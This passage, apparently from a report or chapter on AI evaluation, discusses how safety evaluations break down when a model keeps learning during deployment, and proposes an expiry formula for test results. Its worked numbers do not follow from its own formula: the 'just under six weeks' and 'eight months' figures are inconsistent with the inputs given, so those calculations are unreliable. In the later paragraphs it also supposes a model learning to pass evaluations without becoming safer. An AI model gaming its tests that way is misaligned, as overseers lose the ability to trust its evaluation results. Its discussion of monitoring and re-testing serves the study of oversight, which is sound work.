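Monitoring is harder still if the model's weights change as it serves users. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of a programming assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who object when it refuses a request often have a legitimate reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less. After six months, the original safety evaluation no longer describes the model, even though nobody has released a new version. Operators can delete a bad entry from an agent's memory, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights. In January 2026, the initiative thought the most advanced models were still some way from learning like this at scale.

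The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may move from its evaluated state, with automatic re-testing if it goes further, and stating how long each evaluation remains valid. It presents these as ideas that still need development. If the level wanders at random, the local-level model gives a simple formula for the second one:

weeks until expiry = (E² − P₀)/q

Here E is the largest typical error the user can accept, P₀ is the variance of the error just after a test, and q is the drift rate. With an accepted error of 5 points, an initial error of 1.5 points and movement of 2 points a week, the result expires after just under six weeks. If the movement could be anywhere from 0.8 to 4.3 points a week, as in the earlier example with twelve batches, the time to expiry ranges from eight months down to about one week.

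The formula sets the expiry date too late if the model keeps changing in one direction, as the assistant does when it learns to refuse less. A steady decline of 2 points a week uses up a 5-point allowance in two and a half weeks. The expiry date should therefore allow for a trend as well as random change.

Testing can also change a model that learns in use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative warns that such a model might learn to pass evaluations instead of becoming safer. The provider could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off, but an outside user cannot make one. Hourly endpoint tests would help little, because they detect any change in the model, and a model that learns in use changes all the time.

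In the longer term, the initiative hopes to check the model's internal workings after each update, for example whether the mechanisms behind its refusals are still there. That could reveal a problem before the model's answers change. But researchers do not yet have mature methods for tracking those mechanisms as a model learns, so for now such a model would need frequent behavioural tests.
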